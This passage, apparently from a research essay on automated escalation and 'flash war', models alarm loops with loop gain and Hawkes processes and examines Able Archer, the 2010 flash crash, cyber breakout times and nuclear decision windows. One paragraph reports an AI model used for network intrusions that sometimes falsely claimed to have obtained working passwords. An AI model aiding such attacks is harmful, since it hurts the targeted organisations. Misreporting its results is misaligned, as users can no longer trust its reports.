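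Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That assumption is a serious weakness in a theory of governments, but it fairly describes software with fixed rules for responding.

### Counting alarms

False alarms are separate events, so it may be easier to count them than to measure hostility. Loop gain, *n*, is the average number of new alarms that one alarm causes:

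n = visible reactions per alarm × chance that the other side classifies each as hostile

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that an alarm leads a military to do four things that its opponent can see: it scrambles fighters, disperses launchers, sends ships to sea and increases its radio traffic. If the opponent has a 20% chance of classifying each as hostile, the gain is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. One error then causes 0.8 new alarms on average, those cause 0.64 more, and so on. The total, including the first alarm, is:

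1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

So one error produces about five alarms before the loop dies out. If each side also knows that the other could fake peaceful behaviour, reassuring evidence counts for less, and the chance of a hostile classification might rise to 25%, for a gain of 1.0. Time pressure and fear lower the threshold for acting, which might raise the chance further to 30%, for a gain of 1.2.

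| What is present | Chance of hostile classification | Loop gain | New alarms in the tenth round | All alarms so far | Eventual average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine error | 20% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Error and deception | 25% | 1.0 | 1 | 11 | No limit |
| Error, deception and a lower threshold | 30% | 1.2 | 6.2 | 32 | No limit |

The same five percentage points would hardly matter in a calmer system, where raising the chance of a hostile classification from 5% to 10% would increase the average total from 1.25 alarms to 1.67. Studying error, deception and haste one at a time can therefore be misleading, because a military might find each tolerable in a separate test and still have a gain above 1 when all three are present.

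Deception and error can also increase the number of first alarms. At a gain of 0.8, a deceiver who plants three convincing false reports causes about 15 alarms in all. The loop still dies out, but 15 alarms give people more chances to do something irreversible.

The cycle time determines how far a growing loop gets before people understand it. With a gain of 1.2 and a cycle of 30 seconds, the loop completes ten rounds in five minutes, and the tenth round produces about six new alarms for the one that started it. With the same gain and a one-hour cycle, the loop would take ten hours to reach that size, so the two governments would have time to talk.

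The two sides need not react equally. If each American alarm causes 1.6 Chinese alarms on average, and each Chinese alarm causes 0.5 American ones, each full round multiplies the number of alarms by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the loop dies out. One side can therefore stop a loop by reacting less, even if its opponent still reacts strongly.

A loop with a gain above 1 can also die out by chance. Suppose the gain is 1.2 and the opponent judges each of the four reactions independently. The chance *s* that a loop dies out by itself satisfies s = (0.7 + 0.3s)⁴, which gives about 60%. A military with a dangerously high gain would therefore have about a one-in-five chance of seeing three false alarms in a row come to nothing, and could conclude that its procedures were safe.

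A long record is more informative. NORAD's officers evaluated 147 possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, and all of them faded. That would have been almost impossible by chance if the gain had been 1.2 throughout. The peacetime gain was probably well below 1, mainly because officers resolved most of the questions without moving any forces. We cannot infer from this what the gain would have been in a crisis.

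### What the counting model leaves out

The gain in the model stays the same from one round to the next. In a real crisis it could rise, because each alarm makes the next one more believable. It could also fall, as officers gather information or run out of forces to move. An air force, for example, can't scramble a fighter again until it has landed.

The model gives every alarm equal weight, although a ship leaving port matters much less than a missile launch. It also assumes that the opponent judges each reaction separately. The reports of November 1956 show why this can be wrong. Someone who sees four military movements at once may classify all or none of them as hostile, which makes the outcome more variable even if the average is unchanged.

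Another omission is that a reaction can calm the other side or make it back down, as the dispersal of American bombers seems to have done in 1978. Fear of a loop may also make leaders careful. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* reproduced by Isegoria, Schelling says a canoe can be safer than a rowing boat if its passengers know how easily it tips over.

Leaders may also want some danger of escalation. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not completely control, to frighten an opponent into giving way. Gavin sees a contradiction between Schelling's advice on brinkmanship and his work on preventing unwanted war. A government that practises brinkmanship has a reason to keep its loop gain fairly high and to let its opponent know.

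In 1961 Schelling advised President Kennedy that, if the United States used nuclear weapons in a conflict over Berlin, it should do so to send a message about risk. The American official Paul Nitze later objected that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and the first would then use twelve. Each response would double the last, even though nobody had misread a sensor.

### RYaN and Able Archer

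The Soviet search in the 1980s for signs of an American nuclear attack is perhaps the best historical case for testing the model. The Soviet leadership ordered the KGB and military intelligence to begin this worldwide search in 1981. It was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Much of the public evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, and from American and East German files that later became public.

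RYaN relied on indicators. In February 1983 the London office received instructions to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours. Officers were also to watch blood-donor centres and report any rise in the price of blood, though Britain did not pay its donors. East German files describe a later KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. Many of the indicators were weak evidence. A ministry's lights may be on because of a budget deadline or the cleaners, so the likelihood ratio of a lit window is close to 1.

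According to Gordievsky, the officers in London did not believe that an attack was coming, but they had to report the indicators anyway. Moscow found the reports alarming and asked for more, which led its officers to find and report more signs. This loop ran inside one organisation and did not need any American reaction. By Gordievsky's account the officers reported every two weeks, so the cycle was very slow compared with anything a machine might do.

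The KGB also had a computer model, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a secret 1990 review that became public in 2015. The model combined some 40,000 weighted factors, which the KGB had chosen largely by studying what had mattered in the Second World War. It expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet experts thought the country would be safe at 60 percent and preferred 70, but by 1984 the figure had reportedly fallen to 45.

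This number measured how tempting an attack might look to Washington, so it affected how likely Soviet leaders thought an attack was before they considered other evidence. It could not show that an attack was coming, but a low score could make a lit window in London seem more significant, even though the window was no better evidence than before.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer, in which officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. They used a new message format and observed periods of radio silence. Tensions were already high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Gordievsky reported that during the exercise Moscow wrongly told its offices in western Europe that American bases had gone on alert, and suggested that this might be the start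 of preparations for a first strike. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland increased their readiness, and American intelligence later received reports that this included preparing nuclear bombs for use.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, then saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised his commander not to raise the American alert level in response. In the model's terms, he brought the gain on his side close to zero for that alarm. The advisory board thought he had made the right choice, but by instinct, since he did not know how the exercise might look from Moscow. With better information about Soviet fears, he might have been even more careful or felt obliged to take precautions.

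People who have studied the evidence disagree about how dangerous this was. The advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". A CIA-led assessment in 1984 had concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that RYaN was hardly working in 1983 and that Soviet-bloc intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise. The historian Mark Kramer has found no sign in the Politburo's records that the top Soviet leadership saw the exercise as a threat. Nate Jones, who helped get many of the American documents released, thinks the danger was real.

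There is fairly strong evidence that some Soviet units went on unusual alert, but weak evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack. Much of the frightening detail depends on Gordievsky, who saw what Moscow told its London office but not what its leaders believed. The sceptics have better access to the leaders' views, but the records are incomplete, and a local commander could have misread the exercise without the Politburo discussing it.

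The episode supports the idea that reporting rules can turn ordinary events into alarms, and that one side can stop a chain by not reacting. It provides no evidence that the gain was above 1, since there was at most one clear step, from a NATO exercise to a Soviet alert. It also cannot confirm the model, because after the event one can choose values for the number of reactions and the chance of misreading that fit almost any outcome.

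### Why nobody can measure the probability of a flash war

No flash war is known to have happened, so nobody can calculate how often they occur. Anyone who gives a probability has to build it from other estimates, usually by multiplying the chances of several steps. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use this method for a related question, how smaller wars could lead to war between great powers. They multiply the rate of smaller conflicts by the chance that great powers get involved on opposing sides, the chance that this causes escalation, and the chance that de-escalation fails.

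Kempkey and colleagues judge only whether AI is likely to raise or lower these factors, without putting numbers on them, and they warn readers not to assume that the effects are large. This restraint is sensible because multiplying the factors would also multiply their errors. Suppose a forecaster multiplies four factors and gets a 1% chance of war, but each factor could be three times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as about 0.01% or as high as 81%.

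The Cold War record narrows this range less than one might hope. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in the American warning system between 1977 and 1984, none of which led to war. With no wars in 1,152 alarms, a rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the chance of war per alarm was below about 3/1,152, or 0.26%. At 144 alarms a year, a chance at that limit would mean a war roughly every three years on average. The real chance was presumably far lower, but we can't establish that from the count alone. The count also comes from a system in which people made the decisions, mostly in peacetime.

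*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario that shows how a loop might work. Governments program their red lines into fleets of drones. The drones overreact to a small border violation, their counterattack crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and the fighting spreads until it kills almost everyone. The gain is above 1 because governments chose aggressive rules, and leaders do not change them for fear of looking weak. The paper presents this scenario as a possibility to avoid and does not estimate its probability.

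A researcher would need both sides' secret records to measure the loop gain between two militaries, and the gain could change with the next software update. Any published probability of flash war therefore has to include a guess about the gain. Researchers have estimated a similar quantity in financial markets, where exchanges record every order and its arrival time.

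## How fast automated loops run in markets and computer networks

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes, then recovered most of the loss within the next 15 minutes. No news explained the fall or the recovery. Investigators could reconstruct from the exchanges' records how rival firms' automated systems had reacted to one another.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

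In September 2010, staff of two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The report centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt on May 6, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market were worth 55% less than early that morning.

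At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which officials later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time". It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, and at 2:41 they began to sell aggressively, partly to one another. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The program was designed as if high volume meant plenty of buyers, but much of the volume came from traders reselling the same contracts.

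Under such a rule, the program's own sales could lead it to sell more. If each contract it sells changes hands *m* times within a minute, that adds *m* to the volume, and the program then sells 0.09 × *m* more. By this rough calculation, the loop gain is above 1 when contracts change hands more than about 11 times on average. In the worst 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, so the reselling was very intense, but it was too brief to show that the gain stayed above 1.

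By 2:45:28 the waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the price had dropped a further 1.7% in 15 seconds. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the safeguard is meant to stop a cascade of orders from moving the price more than a set amount, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or a little over half a percent. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it does every morning.

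Prices began to rise almost immediately. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was recovering, so its sales alone cannot explain the direction of prices.

The crisis in individual shares began around 2:45, when many firms' trading systems stopped, as they were set to do if prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or the result of bad data, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Each firm that withdrew protected itself but left fewer buyers for everyone else. Some sell orders could be matched only with placeholder bids, which nobody had expected to be used. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

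After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels.

### Disputes about the cause

CME Group, which owns the exchange, thought the regulators had put too much weight on the fund. It pointed out that the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising (CME Group, 2010). The low share is consistent with the regulators' account, because a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will make only 4.5% of current sales if volume doubles from one minute to the next.

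The high-frequency traders do not seem to have changed their behaviour during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared these traders' activity second by second with the previous three days and found the same relationship between prices and holdings. The high-frequency traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Trading rules that worked on an ordinary day could therefore contribute to a crash even if no program malfunctioned.

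In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasise a breakdown in arbitrage, the practice of buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Arbitrage normally keeps prices in different markets close together. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares for which it failed first were also the first to crash.

The pause may not have caused the recovery either. CME Group credits it with giving traders time to place new orders. The timing fits, since CME Group reported that the price rose from 1,056.75 to 1,097 in the three minutes after trading resumed. But *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) found that a public data feed had been reporting trades later and later as prices fell. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the feed began to label those trades as late. Traders may have come back because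 they could now tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary for the labelling to help.

### The trader in his parents' house

Five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his bedroom in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that one intends to cancel. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price levels above the market, where others could see them but were unlikely to accept them, and moved the orders when the price moved.

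The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes what Sarao admitted about the day of the crash. His program ran for more than four hours in all and changed its orders over 81,000 times. Those orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market before he cancelled them at 2:40 New York time. The court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. He made about $879,000 that day, according to the criminal complaint, published by BrokeAndBroker as *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*.

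Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he had spent four months in jail and helped prosecutors with other cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao was guilty of deception, but Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They analysed the full record of orders and found almost no relationship between later prices and sell orders like his, which were priced far from the market. They could not rule out that some firm's program was designed to detect such orders and withdrew from the market because of them, since nobody outside those firms can inspect the programs. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao had used his own program on more than 400 trading days, and only one of those days brought a crash of this kind. He also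 cancelled the orders about a minute before the steepest fall began, although they could already have driven some buyers away by then. At most, then, his deception weakened a market that was already fragile.

The investigators could have found the false orders in 2010. James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist at the time, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that they had the complete record of orders but had not thought to look for spoofing.

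### False news in 2013 and 2025

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9% in about three minutes, which briefly removed some $136 billion from the value of its companies. Prices recovered within a few more minutes, after the news agency and the White House said that the post was false. Some trading programs scanned news and social media for alarming words, but people also read the post, and it is impossible to tell from prices alone how much of the selling was automatic.

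A much larger episode followed on 7 April 2025, as share prices fell steeply over new American tariffs. Posts on X falsely claimed that Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs for every country but China. Hassett had given no clear answer when a television interviewer asked him about a pause. Accounts with many followers repeated the claim, and then so did the broadcaster CNBC and the news agency Reuters. American shares gained more than $2 trillion in about ten minutes and lost most of it soon after the White House called the story fake. Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries.

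In both cases a denial quickly ended the episode because traders had little reason to think the White House was lying. Military rivals rarely trust each other's denials that much.

### Jumps too fast for people

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues studied price jumps lasting less than a second and a half. They counted a jump only if the share price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%. An early version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 such jumps between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day across the market.

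These jumps became much more common at durations below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a change from a market in which people and machines interact to one in which only machines do. They cite evidence that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in trouble.

However, prices can jump quickly without machines reacting to each other. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon (2012) attribute such events largely to a type of order that lets one trader sweep through the waiting orders on several exchanges at once. If few orders are waiting, a single large sale can push the price down ten steps before anyone reacts. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) also finds that liquidity, meaning how much others are ready to buy or sell near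 the current price, is a dominant factor. The 18,520 events are therefore good evidence that markets can move before people respond, but weaker evidence of loops between machines. Nearly all of them ended without a market-wide crash.

### Measuring the gain

To estimate how much market activity comes from earlier activity, researchers use a model that the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time *t* is:

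λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of events that come from outside, such as price changes caused by news. Each earlier event, at time tᵢ, raises the rate by an amount φ that fades over time. The total of φ over all later times is *n*, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. Statisticians call *n* the branching ratio, and it corresponds to loop gain in the model of alarms.

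If *n* is below 1, it also equals the share of all events that were triggered by earlier ones. With *n* at 0.8, one outside event, like the false alarm in the earlier example, produces an average of five events including itself, so four of the five are triggered.

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted the model to 24 million changes in the E-mini's price between 1998 and 2010. They estimated that outside information accounted for 70% of price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007. So *n* rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7, and the average number of price changes produced by an outside event, including the first, rose from 1.4 to more than 3.3. They linked the rise to automated trading.

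*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) found no such rise. Filimonov and Sornette had fitted the model to windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that an event's influence fades quickly. Hardiman and colleagues used two-month periods and let the influence fade much more slowly. Their estimates of *n* stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011, so on their account markets were near the tipping point even before high-frequency trading became common.

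They then tested whether the earlier method could have produced the rise by itself. They generated artificial data in which *n* was always exactly 1 and only the reactions became faster over the years. When they analysed these data in 30-minute windows, as Filimonov and Sornette had done, *n* appeared to start well below 1 and climb steadily. In 1998 many reactions took longer than half an hour, so the windows missed them, but more fell inside the windows as reactions sped up.

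Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). They generated their own artificial data, in which no event triggered any other but the background rate sometimes changed. Fitting the model to those data could give an *n* near 1 when the true value was 0.

A shortcut proposed by Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, makes the difficulty easier to see. Count the events in many windows of equal length, and take the mean and the variance of the counts. If the windows are long enough, then:

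n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

Counts of independent events at a steady rate have a variance equal to their mean, so *n* is 0. If the mean is 100 and the variance is 2,500, *n* is 1 − √(100/2,500) = 0.8. But a few days of heavy news would also increase the variance, which would raise *n* even if no event triggered another.

Whether *n* is nearer 0.7 or 1 matters because 1 is the tipping point. Both teams agree that fast reactions account for more of the activity than they used to. If Hardiman and colleagues are right, automation has mainly shortened the cycle time and left *n* unchanged. Even an *n* close to 1 would not mean that markets are always about to crash, because the model does not distinguish upward from downward price changes, and many of the triggered changes reverse earlier ones.

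### Intruders and defenders

The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between servers in January 2003, at first doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (David Moore and colleagues, 2003). At that rate, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000, about the number it reached, in under two and a half minutes. But the copies clogged the networks they travelled on, which slowed its spread, and the worm took about ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines.

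Most criminal intruders spread more selectively. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to another machine in it. Its *2025 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 48 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2024 and a fastest time of 51 seconds. The 2026 edition gives an average of 29 minutes for 2025 and a fastest time of 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and sees mainly its own customers' networks, but the drop is large.

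AI agents can now carry out most of a network intrusion. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation, at times making several requests a second, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also sometimes wrongly reported that it had obtained working passwords, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

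Defenders can act just as fast once they know what to stop, since security software can cut an infected computer off from the network in seconds. Detecting an intruder takes far longer, typically 11 days in 2024 and 14 days in 2025, according to Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. Repairs are getting faster. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems took 45 minutes on average to find and fix flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software. The owners of real systems would still have to test and install such repairs.

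None of these figures measures an escalation loop, which would need defences that strike back at the attacker's machines. Cutting off an infected computer does nothing to those machines, so the attacker has no new alarm to respond to.

There is no public record of one state's software automatically retaliating against another state. The nearest thing is an allegation that Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, made to *Wired* in 2014. He said the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which could block an incoming cyberattack and fire back without human involvement. He worried that attackers could route their traffic through an innocent country and make it the target. The agency never confirmed that the program could fire back on its own. States keep such operations secret, so the lack of a known case is only modest evidence that none has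 occurred.

In the known cyber exchanges between states, governments have responded much more slowly than the code operated. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. The two governments publicly blamed Russia the following February, and the United States imposed sanctions in March.

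### Where the market analogy breaks down

Scharre pointed out that war has no arbiter who can call a pause, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article on flash war raises the same reservation about copying market safeguards. Even in 2010 the exchange's power to stop its traders was limited, because a pause in Chicago did not pause trading in New York. The firms' separate decisions to stop show the effects uncoordinated pauses can have. A trading firm can switch off its programs and be fairly safe, unlike a warship that switches off its defences during an attack.

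Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. By the evening of 6 May, they had cancelled the most absurd of that day's trades, although sellers who had received a price 50% too low had to accept it. An army can return its launchers to their shelters, but nobody can undo a missile strike on a radar station or the deaths of its crew.

Markets have a source of restraint that war may lack. When a share falls far below what it is worth, someone can profit by buying it, and the purchase pushes the price back up. In war, weakness can instead lead to escalation, if an opponent sees a chance to attack or the weakened side fears it will soon be unable to respond.

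Most military reactions, however, are much slower than trades. A computer can place an order in less than a millisecond, but fighters take minutes to get into the air and ships take hours to leave port, and the other side must then detect the movement. A loop that depends on such movements cannot complete a round in seconds, however fast the software is. Market speeds are more relevant to reactions that need little or no movement, such as jamming, cyberattacks, and air defences firing at drones or missiles already within range.

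## How long people have to decide, and whether they catch the error

A person can interrupt an escalation loop only within a decision window, which is the time between learning of an apparent threat and the last moment when a decision still matters. The window can last from a few seconds to several days, depending on the threat. A longer window allows more checking, but people don't always use the time to look for a mistake.

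### From seconds to hours

If leaders want to act before a ballistic missile lands, the window can't be longer than its flight. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile on the most fuel-efficient path takes about this long to cover a distance *R*:

T = √(2R / g)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A range of 300 kilometres gives about 4 minutes, and 2,000 kilometres gives about 11. The estimate is too low for very long flights, where the curve of the Earth matters more. For 10,000 kilometres it gives 24 minutes, but a real flight takes closer to 30.

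| Threat | Time available | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft near an air-defence unit | About a minute or less | The Patriot crew in Kuwait in 2003 had about a minute. By Iran's timeline, the operator who shot down Flight 752 fired after 43 seconds |
| A short-range ballistic missile | 4 to 5 minutes from launch | Formula above, for 300 to 500 km |
| A nuclear missile from a submarine | About 11 minutes from launch | Formula above, for 2,000 km |
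| An intercontinental nuclear missile | Less than 30 minutes from launch | Amoroso and colleagues |
| An intruder in a computer network | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike's figures for 2025, from first access until the intruder reaches another machine |
| An intelligence report that prompts a raid | Probably hours or days | A guess from the 2026 Chinese ship incident, for which no timeline is public |

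The missile figures are upper limits on the time people have to decide, because sensors need time to detect a launch and a response takes time to carry out. A submarine can also shorten the flight by firing from closer or on a flatter path.

Even when someone spots an error, an order to stop may not come quickly. In the Red Sea in December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook fighter jets from its own carrier group for anti-ship missiles of the kind Yemen's Houthi movement had been firing. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the cruiser fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. One hit a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed a second jet.

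At 11:25 a legal officer in the group noticed that one of the supposed missiles was marked as a friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A faster order could hardly have saved the first jet, but the cruiser had also targeted a third jet, which it did not fire at.

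### How a nuclear warning uses up the time

A nuclear warning goes through four stages:

- **Detection:** Satellites or radars register a possible launch.
- **Assessment:** Duty officers compare the sensors and judge whether the signal is real.
- **Conference:** The officers bring in senior commanders and then the national leader.
- **Decision:** The leader chooses whether to respond, and how.

If the leader orders a launch, crews also need time to carry it out. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how people receive and verify the information. So faster software can help more with assessing warnings than with detecting launches.

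The first three stages take roughly the same time however far the missile flies, so a shorter flight mostly cuts the time the leader has to decide. The flight times below are approximate, and the other times are invented.

| Stage | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Assessment | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Conference | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
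| Leader's decision | 22 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Carrying out the order | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | 30 minutes | 11 minutes |

The submarine missile's flight is about a third as long as the intercontinental missile's, but the leader has only about a seventh of the time to decide. Those three minutes are close to the four or five that Odom thought remained during the false submarine alarm of October 1979. Two minutes for assessment may be too short. A month after Odom's call, NORAD's staff took up to six minutes to judge the test data spurious. If assessment took six minutes, the leader in the table would still have 18 minutes to decide about the intercontinental missile but none for the submarine missile.

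Evidence can also arrive too late to be useful. In 1983, Petrov waited 23 minutes for proof that no missiles were coming. In the example with the longer flight, the leader has to decide by the 27th minute, so proof that took as long as Petrov's would arrive four minutes before that deadline.

This deadline applies only to a leader who wants to launch before the missile lands. A leader who trusts that enough weapons will survive to retaliate can wait until after the predicted impact, when the lack of an explosion would show that the alarm was false.

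### Whether flight time limits the speed of a crisis

One objection to the idea of a nuclear flash war is that an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, however fast the computers are. A country that receives a warning gains very little by deciding in ten seconds instead of ten minutes, provided that enough of its weapons would survive an attack or could be launched in time. It may gain a great deal by waiting, because another sensor may show that the alarm is false. In most of the known nuclear false alarms, officers looked for evidence of an error before doing anything irreversible.

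By this argument, flash wars are mainly a danger where a weapon takes effect almost as soon as someone decides to use it. Such cases would include cyber operations, short-range combat and attacks with directed-energy weapons, which use lasers or microwaves. A laser beam crosses 10 kilometres in about 33 millionths of a second, but it may have to stay on a target for several seconds to damage it.

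We can check the argument by splitting the cycle time of an escalation loop into two parts. Let *d* be the time one side takes to decide, and *p* the time for everything physical, including moving forces and the other side's detection of the movement. If automation cuts the decision time from *d* to *d′*, the loop speeds up by a factor of:

(d + p) / (d′ + p)

Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law. Suppose people take ten minutes to decide and software takes a tenth of a second. If fighters need another ten minutes to take off and appear on the opponent's radar, automation makes the loop only twice as fast. If the response is jamming that takes effect and alerts the opponent within a second, the loop becomes about 550 times as fast. If the response is a missile that flies for 30 minutes, the loop becomes only a third faster.

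The objection is right about intercontinental missiles, but some nuclear rivals are much closer together. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 690 kilometres apart, and the formula gives a missile flight time of roughly six minutes. With the allowances in the table above, an Indian or Pakistani leader who wanted to launch before impact would have no time to decide. The leader would have to wait for the impact, delegate the decision or choose a response in advance.

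Supporters of the flash-war idea can also reply that fast conventional fighting affects what leaders believe before a nuclear warning arrives. In the invented warning system with ten false alarms a year, if leaders put the chance of an attack that week at 1%, an alarm had about a 5% chance of being real. If a week of fast and confusing fighting has raised their estimate to 20%, the same alarm is more likely real than not, even though the sensors and the missile's flight time are the same.

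Conventional fighting has become faster, at least in how quickly commanders get information. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that in the war with Iran, the Maven software reportedly gave American commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Before the war, twenty people using Maven had matched the work of a targeting unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000. American forces struck a thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed government that had a thousand sites struck in a day might well suspect an attempt to disarm it.

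If a fast cyber exchange damaged a network that also carried early-warning data, it might have a similar effect to the attacks on dual-use satellites and radars that worry Acton.

This reply is plausible, but nobody has documented such a case. Slow events can also make leaders expect an attack, as the months of tension before Able Archer did. Speed adds the risk that the next event will arrive before anyone has explained the last one. If several quiet days separate the fighting from the warning, diplomats and analysts have a chance to correct the misunderstanding, and speed matters much less.

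### Whether people overrule a wrong machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, when they act on wrong output such as a false alarm.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a machine's opinion changes people's minds. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone war, participants saw eight greyscale pictures for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a humanoid robot gave its own opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. They were not told that the robot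 disagreed at random in half the cases.

The 135 people in the first experiment changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and reversed their decision about firing in 61.9%. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. They could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, so a deadline does not explain the result. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no significant difference.

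Participants did not defer to the robot completely. The figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, assuming their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree. Those who stuck to their answers had been more confident initially. Participants were also less likely to switch if they had first identified civilians, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

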